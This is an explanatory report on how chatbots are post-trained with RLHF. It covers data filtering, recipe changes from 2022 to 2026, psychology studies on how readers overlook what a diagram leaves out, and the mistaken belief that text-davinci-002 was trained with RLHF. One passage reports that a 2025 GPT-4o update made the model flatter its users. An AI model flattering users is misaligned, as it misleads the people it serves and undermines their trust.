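"Online" training can mean that the model learns from fresh answers or that people keep supplying fresh judgments. PPO is online in the first sense because the policy learns from answers it has just generated, even if the reward model never changes. Anthropic's weekly process was also online in the second sense because people kept judging the newest model. Llama 3's rounds brought in new judgments, but within a round the model learned from a fixed collection of answers. A comparison of "online" and "offline" training can therefore test the effect of fresh answers, fresh judgments or both.

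The evidence for collecting fresh judgments comes from Anthropic's results and the four-round simulation. People disagree about whether a policy must also learn from its own fresh answers. In 2024, Lambert wrote in the newsletter Interconnects that direct preference optimization was easier to scale but that methods like PPO could ultimately perform better. In the same article, a member of the Llama 3 team said that Meta's simpler loop had performed best in the company's tests. That person also valued how easily separate teams could add data for coding or mathematics.

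Llama 2 had five rounds of preference training, Llama 3.1 had six and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B had four. These numbers do not show how many rounds a model needs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether a seventh would have helped Llama 3.1. Lambert thinks the teams probably used several rounds mostly for convenience, since annotation companies deliver data in batches and a series of small training runs lets a team catch problems early.

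Fresh comparisons may also be hard to share between developers. Lambert reports that a team at Hugging Face tried and failed to train one model on preference data collected for another, though the team's data contract was small.

### Filtering prompts and answers

"Filtering" covers several operations that affect training in different ways.

Filtering prompts determines what the model is trained on. Ouyang and colleagues removed duplicates, personal information, and prompts longer than about 1,000 tokens. They also divided the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and the final test. Otherwise, the model could have scored higher on the test by learning the habits of particular customers.

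In RLVR, prompts can become useless during training. *MiMo-V2.6* has the policy write a group of 16 answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below, and training makes the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every answer equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Xiaomi's developers therefore discard these groups.

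This filter depends on what the policy can currently do, so a problem that is too hard at the start can become useful later and then too easy. A single box labeled "dataset" at the top of a diagram cannot show that selection continues throughout training.

Filtering answers determines which behavior the model imitates. In rejection sampling, developers typically generate 10 to 30 or more answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model. Lambert's textbook gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt selects answers with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the five best answers overall selects answers with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which uses the third prompt twice and drops the fifth. If hard prompts tend to get low scores, choosing the best answers overall will remove those prompts from training. According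 to Interconnects, Apple's developers chose the best answer to each prompt for this reason.

### Filtering comparisons and labelers

InstructGPT's developers did little to filter comparisons. They discarded ties. To save money, they had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so they could not identify and remove those on which labelers would have disagreed.

The researchers were much stricter about the labelers. Candidates had to recognize sensitive text, rank answers much as the researchers did and write good responses to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgments and an average score of six out of seven for the written responses, but the final choice was partly subjective. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

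A second group of labelers, hired from the same companies without the screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened labelers did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often (77% of the time, compared with 73%), so screening did not produce a group with unusually consistent judgments. But the unscreened group only evaluated finished models, so nobody knows how a model trained on its judgments would have behaved. The screening test also focused on sensitive material, which makes up a small part of ordinary requests.

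Bai and colleagues deliberately filtered less. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges, so they checked samples of crowdworkers' writing rather than their choices. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more careful checks. They limited most of the work to experienced crowdworkers in the United States after spot checks suggested that data from a wider group was considerably worse, though they did not study this difference systematically.

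### Whether filtering is the most important part

The Interconnects article lists four assumptions behind the post-training recipes of 2024, including that data filtering is "the most important part of training". Lambert also complains that the diagrams Meta and Nvidia published for Llama 3.1 and Nemotron neglect data. If the assumption about filtering is right, every figure and caption examined earlier omits the most important part of training.

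Lambert's evidence is mainly about what developers pay attention to. Most of the Llama 3.1 report deals with preparing data. Apple's report on its models calls data quality "the key to model success". Lambert also says progress at the research institute Ai2 sped up noticeably once its post-training team gave data higher priority. None of this shows what would have happened without the filtering. Developers might also write at length about data because each subject needs its own procedure, while a loss function takes one line.

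The InstructGPT experiments provide some of the numbers that Lambert's article lacks. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, two public collections of standard language tests rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred the team's own SFT model, trained on about 13,000 prompts, to the FLAN model about 70% of the time and to the T0 model about 73% of the time. All three began as the same pretrained model and learned by imitation, so the difference came mostly from the data.

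That is strong evidence that the choice of data can matter more than its quantity. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because the InstructGPT team gained most of its advantage by collecting different data, not by removing bad examples from a shared pool. The comparison also favored InstructGPT's data, since the test prompts came from the same kind of customer as the training prompts. Classification and question answering, which make up much of the public collections, accounted for only about 18% of customer requests.

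Apple's developers tested data selection more directly. They slightly changed the share of each component in their SFT data, retrained the model and measured the effect on a set of tests. They report that this let them find a good mixture and remove the components that contributed least. They also found that the best SFT model did not always lead to the best model after RLHF, so a filter that improves the SFT model may not improve the final one.

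Lambert's own textbook gives a reason to doubt the strongest version of the claim. He writes that a model can recover from some noise in its SFT data if several more training stages follow, and that improving the whole process matters more than perfecting any one stage.

The claim is also hard to test because people use "filtering" for very different steps. In Llama 3's recipe, the reward model influences training only by filtering answers. Removing that filter would remove one of the two ways human preferences reach the model, so it would almost certainly do the model great damage. Removing near-duplicate prompts is also filtering, and skipping that step might do very little. A fair test would remove one kind of filter at a time from a single recipe, then remove the KL penalty and the repeated rounds for comparison. Lambert's article does not report such a test, so its claim is best read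 as an experienced developer's judgment about where effort is most useful.

### How recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

Lambert and Timbers wrote in June 2026 that post-training recipes had changed more in the past year than in the previous three. The table shows the main steps of several recipes from their survey, along with *MiMo-V2.6*, which came out in October.

| Recipe | Order of training | Repetition or branching |
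|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO | Close to a single pass |
| Llama 2, 2023 | SFT, then rejection sampling and PPO | Five rounds |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Reward model, rejection sampling, SFT, direct preference optimization | Six rounds |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | SFT, direct preference optimization, RLVR | Single pass |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning, SFT on selected answers, final reinforcement learning | SFT and reinforcement learning both occur twice |
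| DeepSeek V3.2, 2025 | Six specialist models, SFT on their answers, one mixed reinforcement learning run | Parallel specialists |
| MiMo Flash V2, January 2026 | SFT, about six specialist models, distillation into one model | Parallel specialists |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, June 2026 | SFT, distillation from more than 10 specialist models | Two rounds of distillation |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, October 2026 | Short SFT, then large-scale reinforcement learning | Many kinds of task in one run |

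The belief that training is a single pass is right about Tülu 3, which came out more than a year after Llama 2, so the belief is not simply becoming less accurate with time. Ai2's Olmo 3, from December 2025, keeps Tülu 3's three steps but applies them separately to a version that reasons at length and a version that answers directly.

DeepSeek-R1 gave reinforcement learning a larger role. Its developers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning and no SFT, and used it to produce examples of reasoning for the main model. SFT prepared R1 for reinforcement learning, as it had in InstructGPT, but it also trained the model on cleaned-up examples of reasoning learned through earlier reinforcement learning.

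Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the move to groups of specialist models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and agent tasks in the same run eventually makes the skills compete. Separate teams can each build a specialist without waiting for the others. And researchers had learned how to combine the results through on-policy distillation, which trains one final model on the specialists' probabilities for its answers.

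The final model learns by reducing its KL divergence from the specialists. InstructGPT used KL divergence to keep a model close to its earlier version, but here reducing it is the main training objective, and the reference is a better model. A reader who knows only that "modern recipes dropped the KL penalty" could wrongly conclude that these recipes no longer use KL divergence.

Some recent recipes in the survey do not follow this pattern. GLM-5 goes through reinforcement learning on reasoning, then on agent tasks, then on general requests. The MAI-Thinking-1 recipe combines three specialist models through SFT on their written reasoning and finishes with another reinforcement learning run.

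*MiMo-V2.6* departs from the specialist pattern, although it belongs to the same model family as MiMo Flash V2, where Lambert and Timbers say the pattern began. Its developers put coding, general, visual and cybersecurity tasks into one reinforcement learning run, with 1,568 prompts and about 25,000 answers at each step. For the larger of two models, the run cost $2.6 million and raised the score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6. The developers still use distillation to broaden the model's abilities. Their results suggest that developers can manage competition between skills within a single run, at least with very large batches and careful control of the mix of tasks.

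### What developers do not disclose

These recipes come only from developers who publish them. In their survey, Lambert and Timbers describe models from Meta, Ai2, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. They include one recipe from OpenAI, InstructGPT, and none from Anthropic or Google. About the closed models of 2024, they remark only that the recipes used many stages of RLHF.

A published recipe may omit some steps. Lambert writes in his textbook that no developer had released clear settings for the fine-tuning that follows rejection sampling, even though many well-known models use the method, and that there is no established practice for combining answers from several models. DeepSeek V3.1 had no full report, so Lambert and Timbers had to rely on a short description published with the model. Apple stated that it used "extensive data curation and filtering procedures", but this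 statement doesn't specify what Apple removed or how much difference the filtering made.

The data is even harder to obtain. Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons in 2022, but Interconnects described the human-written data behind commercial models as costly and guarded. It could name only one public dataset of that kind, a set of human-written instructions from Hugging Face. It estimated, partly from figures for Llama 2 and partly from rumors, that Meta spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data. Lambert's textbook also cites rumors that some laboratories add a next-token term to reward model training.

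Outsiders can therefore check a belief about mixing, rounds or filtering against the public record for InstructGPT, Llama 3 or *MiMo-V2.6*. For the most widely used closed chatbots of 2026, they usually cannot tell whether the developer performed a step that a simple diagram leaves out.

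## Experiments on how readers handle missing information

Psychologists have long studied how people handle gaps in a diagram or description. The studies discussed here used materials about cars, ballpoint pens and a school short of water, not diagrams of RLHF. They can show how easily people overlook missing parts in general, but not what anyone believes about chatbots.

### A car that fails to start

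The best-known experiment is in *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted in a 2012 collection). A fault tree is a diagram that groups the possible causes of a failure into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks, such as the risk that buried nuclear waste will leak.

The tree in the experiment showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The named branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. Some college students saw this version, and others saw one of two shortened trees, each missing three of the named branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each category.

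The "all other problems" category shows whether people allow for what is missing. Ignition faults are just as common when the tree omits them, so a careful reader of a shortened tree should count them under "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. Students who saw a tree without the first three should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there.

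*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for students and for professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience. The table adds a column for a reader who ignores the omission completely and scales up the remaining full-tree estimates to total 100%.

| Readers and missing branches | "All other problems" if readers ignored the omission | Actual estimate | If readers fully allowed for the omission |
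|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel and engine missing | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief missing | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the first row answered almost exactly as if the shortened tree were complete. Their estimate for the battery, 43.2%, is what simple scaling would give.

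According to the table, the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment they should have made, while students shown the same tree made almost none. Slovic and colleagues' description of the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people therefore seems a little harsh. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the shortened one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

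A second study found the same effect on the shares people gave to the parts of the system. It also found that people who saw a shortened tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

The instructions for everyone had included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". This is more direct than the InstructGPT caption's pointer to the methods section. A general reminder that a diagram is incomplete may therefore do little good.

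These numbers call for caution for two reasons. The correct answers in the last column come from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, and nobody compared them with records of real breakdowns. The full tree might also distort judgments, because a long list of causes could lead people to exaggerate the ones on it. The experiment still shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which branches the tree includes.

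The task also differs from reading about RLHF. A car's starting failures can be divided by cause into percentages that add up to 100, but a chatbot's behavior can't sensibly be divided that way, with some percentage assigned to the KL penalty. The students were also overlooking things they already knew about, since most people have heard of a car's ignition. A reminder to think harder would not help someone who has never heard of a KL penalty.

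### Why the missing branches go unnoticed

Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found the same bias among managers in the hospitality industry, so it is not limited to cars or students. Fischhoff and colleagues had also favored availability as the explanation. People judge a cause to be common if examples come to mind easily, and a branch left off the page brings no examples to mind.

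Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this explanation against two others. The first is ambiguity. A reader may think of a faulty ignition but count it under "other engine problems" instead of "all other problems". The second is credibility. A reader may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, which would make a low estimate for "all other problems" reasonable.

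To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also observed which causes people could think of and how people categorized them. They concluded that availability broadly threatens estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity can add to the problem.

RLHF diagrams seem likely to be ambiguous. A reader who knows that developers filter their data may assume the box labeled "dataset" includes the filtering, and one who knows about the KL penalty may count it as part of the "reward". Neither reader has a false belief, although both might fail a test of what the diagram leaves out. The credibility of the source also matters, because readers are not careless to trust that the InstructGPT researchers drew the main steps of their own method.

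In the first of four experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, though they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. This finding fits the mechanics' results in the table better than it fits the description of mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people.

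Ofir also found that people who had to think of many additional causes gave *lower* estimates for "all other problems" than people who had to think of only a few, which complicates attempts to correct the bias. They seem to have taken the difficulty of producing a long list as a sign that there was not much left to find. In later experiments in the same work, this effect came from people with less knowledge, while those with more knowledge relied on the causes they had recalled.

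If this carries over to RLHF, a newcomer asked to list everything a diagram might omit might struggle to name a second item and conclude that the diagram was nearly complete. An engineer who had trained such models would name several omissions and become more cautious. Telling newcomers what is missing is probably safer than asking them to guess.

Consumer researchers call a similar bias omission neglect. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022), people who show this bias treat a description as complete when something important is missing. They may not notice the gap, or they may assume that the missing information resembles what they can see.

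In one experiment by Mantel and colleagues, 39 undergraduates read about a fictitious pen with four attractive features, such as writing smoothly, then rated those features and four that the description had not mentioned, such as ink that doesn't smear. Students in a neutral mood gave the unmentioned features an average of 5.1 out of 7, not far below the 5.8 they gave the features they had read about. Students in a better mood, after a task with pleasant words, gave the unmentioned features 4.3 and were less interested in buying the pen. The researchers take this as a sign that these students had noticed the omission.

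The ratings of unmentioned features are relevant to training diagrams, but the effect of mood mostly isn't. A reader who sees only steps that raise the reward model's score may assume that any omitted steps also raise it. That reader would not only miss the KL penalty but also be wrong about the direction of its effect, since it works against the score.

Omission neglect is not inevitable. Mantel and colleagues cite earlier work in which expertise and explicit cues made people more likely to notice missing information.

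Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Slovic and colleagues describe a study that compared two American newspapers' reporting of 41 causes of death with people's estimates of how common each cause was. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. The correlation between the number of deaths people estimated and the number reported was about 0.70. With the true death rates held constant, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers.

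Slovic and colleagues do not conclude that the newspapers misled their readers, because editors may also print what readers already care about. The same problem arises when a mistaken account of RLHF reprints the three-step diagram, because the writer may have held the mistaken belief before seeing the diagram.

### Confidence with half the arguments

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people who overlook missing information feel less sure of themselves. In the study, 1,261 adults in the United States read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school or stay separate.

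A control group of 252 people read seven points: three for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral. The other participants read the neutral point and the three arguments for only one side, with no indication that another side existed.

The one-sided articles had a large effect on people's recommendations. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who had read only the arguments against.

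Yet people with about half the information rated it as highly as the control group rated theirs on a scale covering quantity, relevance, importance and trustworthiness. The groups differed by 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They felt as competent to make the decision as the control group did, and on average people in every group expected most others to agree with them.

They were also more confident in their recommendations, at 0.71 compared with 0.65 for the control group. This result deserves less weight than the others because it was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not specified the hypothesis in advance. But it has a simple explanation, since the control group had read three good arguments against whatever they chose.

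On average, the participants reported a moderate number of remaining questions, and most were curious to read a second article. But they had no sense that the missing information might change their answer.

Half of the people in the one-sided groups then read the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these people would mostly defend their first recommendation, and about two-thirds did keep it. But enough switched that final support for merging, 52% across the two groups, was comparable to the control group's. Their confidence also fell, from 0.71 to 0.67. The effect of the partial information was therefore correctable, at least within a single session.

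Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that this was easy because nobody had strong opinions about a fictional school. In a 1979 study, people with strong opinions about capital punishment did not move closer to agreement after seeing new evidence. A student who learned about RLHF from a diagram last week is probably more like the participants in the school study, while a researcher who has published an argument that depends on the diagram may be harder to persuade.

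The researchers acknowledge the obvious objection that participants could hardly be blamed for overlooking the withheld arguments, since they had no way of knowing about them. They reply that people are often in this position in real life. The objection has less force for someone reading the InstructGPT paper, who can turn to the formula, than for someone who sees a copy of its figure on a slide and is in much the same position as the participants.

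The omitted arguments were also all on one side, which maximized the effect of leaving them out. The parts missing from the three-step diagram vary more in their effect. Omitting the KL penalty pushes readers toward a particular mistake, but it is less clear what false belief would follow from omitting prompt deduplication.

### What users of neural-network diagrams want

The correction in the school study depended on people reading the second article, which the researchers gave them. Readers of a technical paper have to decide for themselves whether to read beyond the diagram. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (2020), Marshall, Freitas and Jay interviewed 12 people about this, nine of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and three of them data scientists. The example diagrams showed the structure of neural-network systems, mostly for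 language or vision, and did not show RLHF.

Three of the 12 participants read the diagram before the text, one of them before the abstract. All three said they were short of time and used the diagram to decide whether a paper was relevant. Another participant read the text around a diagram only when the diagram was confusing. This is a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't protect against omissions, because a diagram with a missing part can still be clear, which gives the reader no reason to check the text.

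The participants did notice some gaps. Nine complained about unexplained symbols, and others wanted a key or labels for the inputs and outputs. Readers can notice these gaps because the diagram contains something that needs explaining. When a diagram omits the KL penalty entirely, there is no unexplained symbol for readers to notice.

Nine participants thought a diagram should give an overview of the system. Ten considered implementation details such as hyperparameters unnecessary. Hyperparameters are settings developers choose for training, such as the learning rate or the strength of the KL penalty, β. Most of these readers would therefore not have minded that the InstructGPT figure omits the value of β.

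The interviews by Marshall and colleagues give some support for leaving numbers out of diagrams, but rather less for leaving out the terms those numbers multiply. Participants often wanted diagrams to show specific functions such as the "loss", the quantity that training tries to reduce. In InstructGPT, this includes both the KL penalty and pretraining-data mixing. Eight participants wanted more than one diagram, typically an overview and detailed drawings of particular parts, which would leave room for both the terms and their numbers.

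Readers also disagreed about how literally to take diagrams. When one showed a row of four circles, one participant insisted that the number was exact, while others thought it was arbitrary or wanted to check the text. Similarly, some people may take the numbers 1 to 3 in the InstructGPT figure as a strict order of work, and others as a rough guide.

Marshall and colleagues interviewed 12 people they already knew, who discussed diagrams taken out of their papers. They did not check whether anyone had understood the diagrams correctly. The interviews are good evidence that some experts rely on diagrams first, but they cannot show how often this leads to errors.

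Omissions like those in RLHF diagrams seem to be common in the wider field, judging by two later papers from the same researchers. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (2021) examines 40 diagrams from 2016–2018 conference papers. Only 10% indicated any data resources, so the diagrams were unlikely to show data filtering. *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (2021) observes that researchers think hard about the loss function but write it in mathematical notation, outside the diagram. The InstructGPT paper does this with its KL penalty and pretraining term. Its figure followed an existing practice, and experienced readers may know to look for the loss function elsewhere.

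There is also good evidence that diagrams, including simple ones, help readers. Marshall and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Guo and others, which found that diagrams moderately improved people's understanding of educational texts. Butcher (2006), in *Learning from Text with Diagrams*, compared students who learned about the heart from text alone, text with simplified diagrams, or text with more detailed and accurate diagrams. Both kinds of diagram helped students understand how the heart worked and reduced their errors. The simplified diagrams were better for learning facts.

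Butcher's result is strong evidence that not every omission does harm. Adding the KL penalty, data mixing, repeated rounds and filtering to a single figure could leave beginners understanding less. However, Butcher's students also had the text, and the simplified diagrams were designed to highlight the most important structural relations in the heart. A drawing that left out a valve would be a different kind of simplification. Whether the three-step diagram is a good simplification depends on whether the KL penalty is essential, like a valve, or a detail, like a minor blood vessel. The experiments on over-optimization suggest that training needs either the penalty or a substitute for it, even if that is only a rule for when to stop.

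### The waterfall diagram

Software engineering has a famous case of a diagram that lost its feedback loops. Winston Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* includes a figure in which a project moves through seven steps, from system requirements to operations, with no way to return to an earlier step. Later writers called this the "waterfall" model, a name Royce did not use, and many textbooks presented it as a method in which each step ends before the next begins.

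Royce's next figures have arrows that run backward. In one, each step can send work back to the step before it. Royce believed in this idea but warned that implementing it so simply was risky and "invites failure", because testing comes near the end and can reveal problems that force a team to redesign the program or even change the requirements. The paper recommends several precautions, including building an early trial version and involving the customer throughout. People who know only the first seven-step figure miss much of the argument.

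The popular correction that Royce was attacking the waterfall is also overstated. Royce's recommended process still follows the same steps in roughly the same order, and he hoped to limit most backtracking to neighboring steps.

The consequences are more disputed. In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted DOD-STD-2167, a standard for software contractors. Critics blame it for imposing a single pass through the steps on large military projects, and some trace that approach to a misreading of Royce. Craig Larman, a software consultant, reports in *Agile and Iterative Development* that the standard's principal author later regretted its rigidity and said he had not known enough about iterative methods at the time.

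Even if this account is right, it does not show that a diagram was responsible. Larman's source pointed to common knowledge and other standards of the period. Engineers had described software development as a series of stages since at least 1956. A government that buys software under contract also has its own reasons to want fixed stages, since it can attach documents, reviews and payments to them. The department's 1988 revision of the standard allowed activities to overlap and repeat, which is some evidence against the claim that official policy simply copied the diagram.

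The closest parallel with RLHF is in how the figures spread. OpenAI's page introducing ChatGPT mentioned repeated rounds in its text but not in its diagram, and Royce's warnings are in the text and figures after his seven-step figure, so a copy of either picture alone omits the qualification. But Royce drew return arrows, which later writers dropped, and the InstructGPT figure never had any. In both cases, it is much easier to show that a simplified picture spread than that it changed what anyone did.

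## Explanations of model behavior checked against later disclosures

Outsiders can rarely check an explanation that traces a chatbot's behavior to its training, but later disclosures made this possible for two OpenAI models. In 2022, researchers blamed RLHF for the repetitive answers of text-davinci-002, but it then emerged that OpenAI had trained the model with a different method. In 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, and OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of what went wrong. In each case, one can ask whether the explanation was false, whether it would have been true if the three-step diagram were complete, and whether anyone believed it because of the diagram.

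### A model that favored the number 97

When OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022, it called RLHF its "core technique" and showed a three-step diagram. It also said the InstructGPT models were now the default in its API, the service through which developers use its models. In a footnote, however, OpenAI explained that the models in the API were updated versions trained on the same human feedback data, using a "similar but slightly different" method that it promised to describe in a later publication.

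The distinction was easy to miss. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) said people had rated the models' responses during training, then reported that "the model" was now the API's default.

On November 8, 2022, janus, a pseudonymous writer who worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a post titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". It compared one of the API models, text-davinci-002, with davinci, the original GPT-3. Mode collapse means that a model keeps giving a few outputs when many others would be reasonable. The post also appeared on Conjecture's website as *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022).

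When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving single tokens a probability above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model's answers were strongly skewed toward 97. The original GPT-3's answers were spread fairly evenly, with a slight skew toward 42.

The answers were also hard to change. In one test, janus inserted an odd remark about shadows into the middle of the answer about bugs. The model worked the remark into its next words, then finished with exactly the same sentence as before. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, had little effect at 1.4 and soon made the text incoherent at 1.9. But the collapse was not universal, since the model's random numbers were fairly evenly spread when janus had it imitate a Python interpreter.

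Eleven days later, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had indicated that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and janus had only just found the footnote in OpenAI's announcement.

In the correction, janus could not say exactly how the assumption had taken hold, but thought it was partly because nobody had objected to it. Over several months, janus had talked to dozens of people about the model's odd behavior "due to RLHF", including people who seemed likely to know. RLHF also looked like a good explanation because pretraining trains a model to stay uncertain when the text could continue in many ways, while reinforcement learning tends to remove that uncertainty. Other people had made the same assumption on Twitter and in forum posts, and janus apologized for contributing to a "misinformation cascade".

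### What OpenAI had done instead

OpenAI named the other method, FeedME, on a web page called "Model index for researchers". Commenters on janus's correction reported that FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers rated seven out of seven. It resembles rejection sampling, except that people rather than a reward model choose the outputs.

The index listed a newer model, text-davinci-003, as trained with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* drew the same contrast, calling text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model. By June 2023, OpenAI's ordinary model list, reproduced in the blog post *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), also described text-davinci-002 as trained with supervised fine-tuning "instead of reinforcement learning".

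Whether janus could have avoided the mistake depends partly on when the index was published. A participant in a later forum dispute dated it to October 2022, early enough for janus to have checked it before posting. But a commenter on the correction described the index as just released and quoted its entry for text-davinci-003, which came out in late November, so at least that version of the index appeared too late to help.

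RLHF may still have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, told one commenter that the highly rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models (models with only pretraining). If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and had the same habits, text-davinci-002 could have learned them by imitation. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models.

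### The diagram or the missing disclosure

The belief that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF is false in the usual sense of the term. Some people use the term more loosely and count supervised training on highly rated outputs, such as FeedME, as a kind of reinforcement learning. FeedME slightly resembles the simplest reinforcement learning methods, which reinforce a model's successful answers and ignore the rest, but those methods use new answers from the model being trained, while FeedME used answers from earlier models.

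The belief would also be true if Figure 2 of the InstructGPT paper fully described the model's training, but the figure shows how OpenAI trained a different model. The four parts missing from the figure are therefore unrelated to the mistake, and a version that included them would still support it.

There is little evidence that the diagram caused the belief, and incomplete disclosure explains the error much better. In the correction, janus mentions conversations, silence and the appeal of the explanation, but no diagram. OpenAI's prose was enough to mislead a reader without the diagram, because it called RLHF the core technique for InstructGPT and also used the name InstructGPT for the models in the API. New information about text-davinci-002 prompted the correction, while the diagram stayed the same.

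People still disagreed in February 2025 about how much to blame OpenAI for this. A forum post that month titled *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* called it "a pretty definitive case of lying". One commenter replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, though anyone who did not read its documentation very carefully could easily have made the mistake, and that individual researchers had done more than the company to clear it up. Another participant asked for a single example of someone who had not made the mistake between the January announcement and the model index.

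"Lying" seems too strong, because OpenAI had disclosed in the footnote on its page by November 2022 that the methods differed. But "slightly different" is a poor description of a method that leaves out reinforcement learning, and the disclosure failed to inform readers, since nearly everyone misread it.

The second belief in janus's original title was that RLHF causes mode collapse. The omissions could matter here, because a reader who does not know about the KL penalty has more reason to expect the policy to settle on one answer. The evidence on whether that belief is false comes from later measurements.

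### Measurements of RLHF and variety

In March 2023, another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of janus's tests using text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. On the original prompt, this model did not collapse to 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's choices were not consistently more varied than the fine-tuned models', and on another prompt they were the least varied.

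The post also reran a story that had puzzled janus, in which the narrator kept leaving just as the plot began. When the original GPT-3 continued the story ten times at a low temperature, the narrator left in six, so this ending did not require fine-tuning on human feedback.

The post explains the results with the KL penalty, which should preserve variety and which ordinary supervised fine-tuning usually lacks. It thus uses a part missing from the diagram to challenge a popular belief about RLHF.

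However, the argument is weaker than it looks. The post describes the penalty as keeping the policy near the base model, but InstructGPT's penalty kept it near the SFT model, so the penalty would have preserved any narrowness that supervised fine-tuning had already caused. The post's support for its claim is a mathematical bound on how much variety can change at a given KL divergence, which its author concedes may be too loose to matter in practice. The author also noted in the comments that Anthropic's paper on its helpful and harmless assistant suggests the penalty may be unnecessary.

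The same post argues that samples from RLHF models were probably not the source of text-davinci-002's collapse, because text-davinci-003 did not collapse in the same way. But text-davinci-003 came out later, so its behavior is only indirect evidence about the older models that supplied the samples.

One commenter objected that the tests measured the wrong thing. In this person's experience, text-davinci-003 was far narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, and it was hard to get away from its cheerful, greeting-card style. The tests measured uncertainty about the next token, which can be high even if a model ends every story with a wedding, because it might have 20 ways to describe one. The post's author had tried using another model to measure how similar whole answers were, but gave up when that model rated similar answers as very different.

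The post's author also added a contrary result from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RLHF, and its probabilities were more concentrated. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, warns that RLHF models may lose the good calibration of pretrained models, with probabilities skewed toward the more likely answers. But poor calibration isn't quite the same as a lack of variety, and comparing a model before and after all its fine-tuning can't show which stage was responsible.

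To separate the stages, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a series of models under controlled conditions and measured the variety of next-token predictions and of finished outputs after each step. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two measures differently. This supports the commenter's objection, since a test of random numbers could miss a change that shows up in poems.

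Studies of reasoning models attribute more of the loss of diversity to supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* compares how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it solves it at least once in several. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. In ten independent attempts, it will almost always succeed at least once. If fine-tuning then makes it give one fixed answer to each problem, and 60% of those answers are right, its success rate will be 60% whether it gets one attempt or ten. The paper found this kind of trade-off during supervised fine-tuning, and later reinforcement learning did not restore the success rate over many attempts.

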